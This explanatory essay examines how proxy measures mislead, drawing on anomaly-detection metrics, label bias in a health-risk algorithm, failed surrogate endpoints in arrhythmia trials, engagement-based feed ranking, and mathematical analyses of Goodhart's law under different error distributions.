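Whether an F1 of 0.244 is poor depends on how common the anomalies were, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It describes a test set of 5,000 anomalous and 45,000 normal points, which is a rate of 10%, but states a rate of about 1.18%. The next table shows what the best fixed cut-off would mean at each rate. Gautam and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so the one given is an estimate that assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups.

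| | If 10% are anomalous | If 1.18% are anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Precision compared with random flagging | 1.8 times | 15 times |
| Share of points flagged | 22% | 2.6% |
| Estimated AUROC | 0.65 | 0.89 |

If 1.18% of the points were anomalies, the scores would be good, and an F1 of 0.244 would mostly reflect how rare the anomalies are. If 10% were anomalies, the scores would be weak. In that case, both default methods would have a lower F1 than flagging every point, and even the best cut-off would beat flagging everything by only 0.06.

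The evidence favours an anomaly rate of 10%. Gautam and colleagues plotted F1 against the share of points flagged, and F1 peaked when they flagged roughly the top 20%. If only 1.18% of points were anomalous, flagging 20% of them could not give an F1 above 0.11, even with perfect scores. The 10% rate implies that 22% were flagged, which fits the plot well. The paper also gives 1.18% as the rate in a smaller test of 5,000 rows, so the figure may have been copied from there by mistake.

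The scores are probably the larger problem. They are better than chance, because default SCS flags about 5% of the points, and flagging 5% at random would give an F1 of 0.07. But only about 3.3% of points in the full collection of recordings are anomalous, and at that rate scores of this quality would reach an F1 of only about 0.11.

The cut-off with the best F1 would not necessarily be an improvement either. At a 10% rate, default SCS finds 600 of the 5,000 anomalies and raises 1,900 false alarms. The best fixed cut-off finds about 1,935 and raises about 8,900. It therefore raises about five more false alarms for each additional anomaly it finds, which is worthwhile only if missing an anomaly is worse than raising those five false alarms.

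The smaller test is the group's main evidence that their training method helps. The new network had an F1 of 0.140, compared with 0.038 for an older one, and its squared reconstruction error was 56% lower. But an anomaly rate of 1.18% in 5,000 rows means 59 anomalies, and no whole number of hits out of 59 gives the reported recall of 0.1119. The smallest counts that fit both networks' precision and recall are 4 hits for the old one and 16 for the new one, out of 143 anomalies. Better reconstruction accompanied better detection, but the gain may be only 12 more anomalies detected. Without the older network's best F1, one can't tell whether its scores or its cut-off were worse.

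### Full credit for a single hit

The same network appears to do far better on NAB, a family of recordings that was not in its training data. Gautam and colleagues report an F1 of 0.984 and a recall of exactly 1 on NAB. They describe these results as *point-adjusted*, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary F1 scores.

Point adjustment changes the predictions before anyone calculates precision and recall. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous segment, the evaluator treats every point in that segment as flagged but leaves false alarms unchanged. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), this raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same predictions. The protocol has a sensible motive, since one alert during a fault may be enough for an operator to react in time.

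The trouble is that a long segment is easy to hit by accident. If a detector flags a share $q$ of all points at random, the chance that it hits a segment of $L$ points at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^L$$

With $q=0.02$ and $L=90$, this is 84%. If 4.2% of all points are anomalous and all segments have length 90, the adjusted recall is 84% and the adjusted precision is 65%, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Without the adjustment, the same random flags have an F1 of 0.03.

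*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores can match or beat published methods on the standard benchmarks, with a point-adjusted F1 of 0.80 to 0.97. Without the adjustment, their F1 was 0.08 to 0.23, about the same as flagging everything. An adjusted F1 of 0.984 on NAB is therefore weak evidence of skill until someone reports the adjusted F1 of random scores on NAB.

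It is less clear whether the figures of 0.16 and 0.244 are point-adjusted too. Gautam and colleagues say that they use adjusted F1 throughout, but the formula they print is the ordinary one. Flagging 20% of points at random would catch at least one point in 89% of ten-point segments, so an adjusted recall of 0.387 would be worse than chance unless the segments were very short. They therefore probably used the ordinary formula for these figures. If the figures are adjusted, the scores are even weaker than they look.

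### How the protocol changes the diagnosis

Point adjustment can also make the cut-off appear to be at fault instead of the scores. The results in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) show this. The paper compares three ways of scoring data from 28 servers, each with 38 measurements a minute. OmniAnomaly is a widely used neural network that models how the measurements develop over time. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older linear method that uses only how they vary together. The third score is the size of the average of the 38 standardised measurements. The researchers tried each score with an automatic cut-off, based on the extreme scores in the training data, and then with the best cut-off according to the test labels. The last column applies the formula above to the paper's averages.

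| Scores | Evaluation | F1, automatic cut-off | Best F1 | Share of shortfall due to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | Point-adjusted | 0.746 | 0.933 | 74% |
| PCA | Point-adjusted | 0.594 | 0.930 | 83% |
| Plain average | Point-adjusted | 0.567 | 0.886 | 74% |
| OmniAnomaly | Ordinary | 0.188 | 0.312 | 15% |
| PCA | Ordinary | 0.245 | 0.485 | 32% |
| Plain average | Ordinary | 0.217 | 0.414 | 25% |

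Point adjustment makes all three kinds of score seem nearly perfect, which would lead an engineer to work on the cut-offs instead. Without the adjustment, most of the shortfall lies in the scores, and the neural network ranks below a plain average. The scores do carry some information, since they do better than flagging everything, which would give an F1 of about 0.08 on the pooled data.

The ordinary measure may be too harsh, though. OmniAnomaly flagged only about 21% of each anomalous segment on average, and on one server it raised about 68 separate alarms within seven segments. An operator who needs one warning per fault would mind the repeated alarms more than the unflagged points. The right diagnosis therefore depends on what the operator needs, and the evaluation has to reflect that.

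Alves and colleagues also ran OmniAnomaly 100 times. Its developers had reported a point-adjusted F1 of 0.886 with the automatic cut-off and 0.962 with the best cut-off. The new runs, averaged by the method closest to the original, gave means of 0.811 and 0.938. Only the most favourable combinations of runs reached the published figures.

### What has replaced point adjustment

Several newer measures still credit whole segments but give less credit for lucky hits. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of its points. Other researchers require a hit within the segment's first few time steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) recommends a composite F-score when one warning per anomaly is enough. This score calculates recall by segment and precision by point, so a hit no longer causes unflagged points to count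 as correct. In the example with 2% random flags, the composite score is 0.08 instead of 0.73.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested how easily detectors with no skill could score well on the replacement measures. The main test used 250 recordings, each with a single anomaly that typically covered 0.34% of the points. A measure failed on a recording if random or otherwise uninformative scores reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With one random attempt, each replacement measure failed on at most 11% of recordings. The results are very different if someone makes 41 attempts and reports only the best.

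| Measure | Fooled by one attempt | Fooled by the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alarms near an anomaly) | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| Adjustment only if half the segment is flagged | 2% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 8% |

A high AUROC in the second step of the diagnosis can be due to chance. A recording with one anomaly contains thousands of points but, in effect, only one positive example. Random scores that vary smoothly over time may happen to be high during that anomaly, so their AUROC scatters widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can look excellent. Their area under the precision–recall curve is close to the base rate, here less than 0.01, and is much less likely to be high by chance. Even so, on NAB, the best of 41 random attempts got a misleadingly high value on one version of this measure for a quarter of the recordings.

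No single measure is generally accepted. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that a good measure should have, such as preferring earlier alarms and penalising repeated ones. It proves that none of 37 existing measures has all nine, and introduces two that do. The properties assume that every additional alarm within the same anomaly is a nuisance and that the labels are correct. $F^*$ also relies on correct labels, because errors in them count against the scores.

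## What happens when the label stands in for the outcome?

A bank's labels record the frauds its investigators heard about, and those may differ from the frauds that happened. If they do, the bank can check the wrong transactions even when its loss function, model and cut-off are all sound.

Suppose 1,000 card payments and 1,000 bank transfers each include 50 frauds. Customers report all the card frauds, but investigators hear of only 10 of the transfer frauds. A model that learns these labels perfectly gives card payments a 5% probability of fraud and transfers 1%. If a missed fraud costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the right cut-off is 2%. The bank then checks every card payment and no transfers, although the two are equally risky.

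Testing the model on new transactions would not reveal the mistake, because the same investigators label those too. About 1% of new transfers would again carry the label "fraud", so the model would look perfectly calibrated. Its measured recall would be 83% (50 of 60 recorded frauds), but its true recall would be 50%. Training on a label $Y$ leads the model towards $\mathbb E[Y\mid x]$, and a held-out test compares the result with $Y$ again, so neither step uses the real outcome $H$. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error, so someone has to measure $H$ separately.

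### Predicting cost in place of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a separate measurement in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied care-management programmes, in which American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. The group obtained one algorithm's scores and the medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th.

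The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

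Care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor access to transport, competing demands from work, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are when it is used to measure illness.

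To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm passed over, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase probably overstates what a better label could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance, and never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold.

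Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The group trained three new models that differed only in their label, then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in held-out data.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
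| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have little warning that the choice of label almost doubles the share of Black patients. The table also shows why the manufacturer's choice made sense for a hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients, since the model trained on costs predicted them best. But none of the labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the study did not test that.

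The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

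### Drugs that improved the measurement

A measurement can describe patients correctly and still mislead doctors about what a treatment will do. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial explains that these beats were a known risk factor for sudden death, but that nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would reduce the risk.

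The trial's doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to either the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded by the proxy measure before the comparison began. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months. The table also gives the causes of death.

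| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The organisers stopped both drugs early. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more of the treated patients died, even though the drug suppressed the extra beats.

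### Why correlation is not enough

A measurement that replaces the clinical outcome in a trial is called a *surrogate endpoint*. The diagram shows how extra heartbeats could predict death and still be a bad surrogate. An arrow means that one thing affects another.

```
             damaged heart muscle
               |              |
               v              v
  drug --> extra beats      death
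    |                         ^
    |                         |
    +-------------------------+
```

Damage to the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. The drug removes the extra beats but leaves the damage, and has a harmful effect of its own.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all heart-attack survivors have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 90% have extra beats and 6% die within a year. Of the other half, 10% have extra beats and 1% die. In both groups, the extra beats have no effect on the risk of death. Overall, 5.5% of people with extra beats die, compared with 1.5% of people without them, so the beats are a good predictor of death. Now suppose a drug eliminates the extra beats but kills 4 in every 100 people who would otherwise have survived the year. Among people with extra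 beats, it raises the death rate from 5.5% to about 9.3%.

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs to illustrate it. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people, so the diagram shows only one possible explanation. The extra beats may also have contributed to some deaths, in which case the drugs' direct harm must have outweighed the benefit of suppressing the beats.

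In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, a test for an effect of the treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome. Leaving out the timing of events, which Prentice included, the main criterion is

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

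Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction. The treatment must also affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. To see what the main criterion achieves, one can split the risk under treatment $z$ by the value of the surrogate:

$$P(T\mid Z=z)=\sum_s P(T\mid S=s)\,P(S=s\mid Z=z)$$

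The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. If extra beats had met the criterion, and more of them meant more deaths, a drug that suppressed them would have lowered mortality. The trial's result therefore rules out extra beats as a valid surrogate for these drugs.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate has to account for the whole effect of the treatment. Checking it also requires a trial that has already measured the true outcome, and a surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may not meet it for another.

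Shared causes also make the check hard to interpret, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. Suppose all heart-attack survivors take the invented drug, which stops the extra beats and has no other effect. Nobody then has extra beats, but 3.5% still die. Among untreated people without extra beats, only 1.5% die. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value therefore makes the drug seem to raise the death rate, although it doesn't change it. The criterion correctly rejects the surrogate here, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret the difference as the drug's own effect.

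### When a surrogate works

Despite these problems, medicine still needs surrogates, because trials take longer and cost more when the outcome is rare or slow to appear, and patients wait for the results. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding good surrogates.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a successful surrogate in early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour carries large amounts of a growth-promoting protein. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die, but only about six for 20% to die or have their cancer return. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. The analysis left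 out one trial with unusual results, and some of this agreement is built in because the surrogate counts deaths as well as recurrences.

Another measure from breast cancer looked just as promising but failed as a surrogate. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour in some of them. These patients had less than half the rate of later recurrence, death and similar events seen in patients with remaining tumour. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of tumours that disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. One possible reason is that doctors treat patients more aggressively after surgery if some tumour remains, which may make up for a weaker first treatment. Comparing treatment effects across past trials distinguished the good surrogate from the bad one, which the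 patient-level correlation could not have done.

A good surrogate can also become less reliable. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to better treatments that patients could receive after their disease had worsened.

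Evidence against a surrogate can also be applied too widely. The arrhythmia trial enrolled only people with a recent heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies face a similar measurement problem every time someone opens a feed. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a general goal such as keeping users entertained does not determine which post a platform should show next. Platforms therefore predict *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking, sharing and replying. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

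In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm matched what users wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, to control for the choice of whom to follow. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

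| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it would have counted as an improvement in a test based on usage.

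The group also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The result does not show what such a ranking would do on a whole platform, because the pool was tiny and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The immediate reactions do not prove a lasting effect either. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on political polarisation over a period of up to three months.

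In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

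The posts that people liked or shared generally fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the algorithm may have shown people more posts like the ones they objected to. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Replies also made up only 6.8% of the engagement, so the evidence on them is limited.

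### Are proxies themselves the problem?

What users say they want and a count of chronic conditions are proxies too. If every usable measure is a proxy, using one can't fully explain what went wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that the harm comes from maximising a fixed proxy, and that proxies are not bad in themselves, since they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

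Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world in which several features matter, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In this model, if someone maximises the proxy completely, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could reduce it and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

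In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. True value is $x+y$, the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising the proxy gives $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$, for a true value of 4.25. The best possible value is 6.64, with $x$ and $y$ both at 3.32. Maximising the proxy therefore makes a world that starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6, worse off, but slightly improves one that starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

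Neth uses this difference to state when maximising a proxy does harm. The condition, called *Actual Balance*, is that some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier condition guaranteed harm only if omitted features could fall far enough, and it excluded any measure of value with a lower limit.

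The model also gives a value for better measurement. In the example, maximising the proxy falls 2.4 short of the best possible value, so finding and maximising the true value is worthwhile if the resources it takes are worth less than that. Often nobody can do this at all, and Neth sees a dilemma for decision theory, because a measure broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to use and a narrow one is unsafe to maximise.

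The weak point is the Actual Balance condition. If it holds, the harm follows almost directly from the theorem, so most of the dispute is about whether it holds in a given case. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins, which depends on how strongly someone optimises the proxy.

Neth's diagnosis fits some of the cases better than others. Nobody was trying to maximise medical spending, and the cost label ranked patients wrongly in ordinary use. The arrhythmia drugs harmed patients directly, without anyone diverting resources from an unmeasured feature. The diagnosis fits Twitter better, because a feed has few places at the top, and a tweet that provokes a reply can displace one the user would rather have seen.

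## When does harder optimisation of a proxy make the outcome worse?

Whether a proxy does harm often depends on how hard someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

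Both versions are about the measure and leave open what happens to the goal, which may keep improving long after the measure stops being informative.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

- *Regressional*: the proxy contains chance errors, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, gives the example of an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder. The winner is probably someone who overestimated it.
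- *Extremal*: selection moves the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. If an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit, its highest readings no longer indicate how much damage the wind will do.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself changes the relationship. A developer who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind there.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the measure in their own interest. According to a popular story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

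Several mechanisms often operate together. The arrhythmia drugs are a causal case because they changed the heartbeat without repairing the heart. The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

### Goal plus error

Let $G$ be the goal, $M$ the proxy and $\xi$ the error, so that $M=G+\xi$. Suppose someone scores many candidates, such as job applicants or settings of a program, and keeps those with the highest $M$. Optimisation pressure is how strictly they select.

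If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances $a$ and $b$, the expected goal at a proxy value of $m$ is

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{a}{a+b}\,m$$

The goal therefore rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy. With $a=b=1$, that share is one half.

| Candidates kept | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation of proxy and goal among them |
|---|---|---|---|
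| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top millionth | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

By Strathern's wording, the measure has largely ceased to be a good one in the last row, because it distinguishes poorly between the remaining candidates and overstates their value by 3.5. But the average value of the goal has risen at every step, and choosing the highest score is still the best policy, as Arbital notes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Each tenfold increase in strictness does add less to the goal than the one before.

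If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy cannot make the average outcome worse than not selecting, whatever the error's distribution. A candidate with goal value $g$ passes the threshold $m$ with probability $P(\xi\ge m-g)$, where $\xi$ is the error. This probability never falls as $g$ rises, so better candidates are at least as likely to pass as worse ones, and the average goal value among those who pass can't be below the average for all candidates. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* makes a similar point about unrelated noise and concludes that a model of real harm needs much stronger assumptions.

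### How the error's tail matters

Harder selection can undo the gains from milder selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

The table shows the average goal value among the candidates kept, for three kinds of independent error in the proxy. Goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each kind of error has a standard deviation of 0.043, so the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99 in all three cases.

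| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 15% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top 4.3% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

With exponential error, $P(\xi\ge x)=e^{-\lambda x}$. Once the threshold is above 1, no candidate can pass without a positive error, and the chance of passing is

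$$P(\xi\ge m-g)=e^{-\lambda m}\,e^{\lambda g}$$

Raising $m$ shrinks this chance by the same factor for every candidate. Fewer candidates pass, but the mix of good and bad stays the same, so their average goal value levels off.

The power-law column uses an error with $P(\xi\ge x)=(\eta/x)^3$ for $x\ge\eta$, where $\eta=0.05$. At a threshold of 1.05, a candidate with a goal of 1 is over 9,000 times as likely to pass as one with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 10, it is only 1.4 times as likely, because both candidates need a very large error and the goal contributes very little towards the threshold. For a threshold $m$ of at least $1+\eta$, the average goal among candidates that pass is $m/(2m-1)$. As $m$ rises, this falls towards 0.5, the average without selection.

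Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions for independent errors. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal a sufficiently lighter one, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of selection disappears, which is a milder outcome than the word suggests. (The language-model reward scores they examined looked light-tailed.)

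The result changes again when both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates then approaches 1, so extreme proxy scores mostly come from candidates that are also extreme on the goal.

From the cases with a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb. If the correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than

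$$\alpha=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 supports taking roughly the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are a useful warning against trusting a high correlation, but they are a poor guide to when to stop selecting. In the table above, the rule would stop at about the top 15%, but continuing to the top 4.3% raises the average goal from 0.92 to 0.96, even with power-law error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use 1 as the variance of the evenly spread goal when it is 1/12, which affects the constants. With normal errors, their approximation suggests that a correlation of 0.99 holds up reasonably well until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. In one of their examples with a power-law goal, the decline begins at around one candidate in four million, while the rule would have stopped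 at one in 256.

### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues assume in their theorems on selecting high scores that goal and error are independent, but they say this assumption seems to fail in practice.

Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet the action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time. Picking it therefore yields about −$17 on average, while picking an action at random would yield −$5. Statisticians call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. It does more damage here than it could if the errors were independent of the actions' value, because the worst actions have the largest errors.

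El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of harm has no limit. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the error would not reveal this risk.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change the user's taste. In designing the measure, the system's designers greatly underestimated how much past suggestions influenced the user. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest measure achieved a goal value of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a suggestive toy example, since they chose both the user's behaviour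 and the designers' mistake.

Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence more systematically. If goal and error are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the expected goal above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the goal rises two-thirds as much as the proxy if $c=0$, 60% as much if $c=1$, and equally if $c=-1$. Negative dependence helps here because a candidate has to be even better to score highly despite it. The result requires the goal to vary more than the error. Otherwise $a+c$ can be negative, and harder selection then lowers the goal even though everything is normally distributed. But a negative $a+c$ also means that the proxy and goal are negatively correlated before any selection, so a check on ordinary data would reveal the problem.

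Their second case pairs an exponentially distributed goal, averaging 1, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. If $b$ now stands for the power that sets how fast the error's tail thins out, the expected goal is approximately

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

which goes to zero, the lowest value the goal can take. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail, and it makes the goal fall *faster*. With $\eta=1$ and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.0001 for $b=5$. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case, where heavy tails do the damage.

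The reversal comes partly from measuring selection by the threshold. The share of candidates above the threshold is also about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, so far fewer candidates pass a threshold of 10 when the tail is lighter. If we keep the top 1% each time instead, the average goal is about 0.01 for any $b$. This average depends on bad candidates having the large errors, and the weight of the tail makes little difference. Maier and colleagues separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones by comparing the tails of goal and error, but that comparison isn't enough if goal and error are related.

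### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy that omits part of the goal creates this kind of dependence, because improving the measured part may take resources from the rest. *Constructing Goodhart* uses an old story in which Soviet planners judged nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories supposedly produced vast quantities of tiny, useless ones. Buying another machine raises the number without affecting the nails' size or strength, so the count is a fine proxy for that decision. Switching to a smaller mould also raises the number, but it makes the nails smaller.

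Even a smaller mould would help if the factory had been making giant nails that nobody could use. The essay argues that most real organisations have already made the improvements that make nothing else worse, because nobody objects to them, leaving only trade-offs in which improving one indicator must harm another. The overall result may still improve for a while if the factory was making too few nails.

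The model of omitted features that Neth builds on, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), follows the same pattern. In their main example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure.

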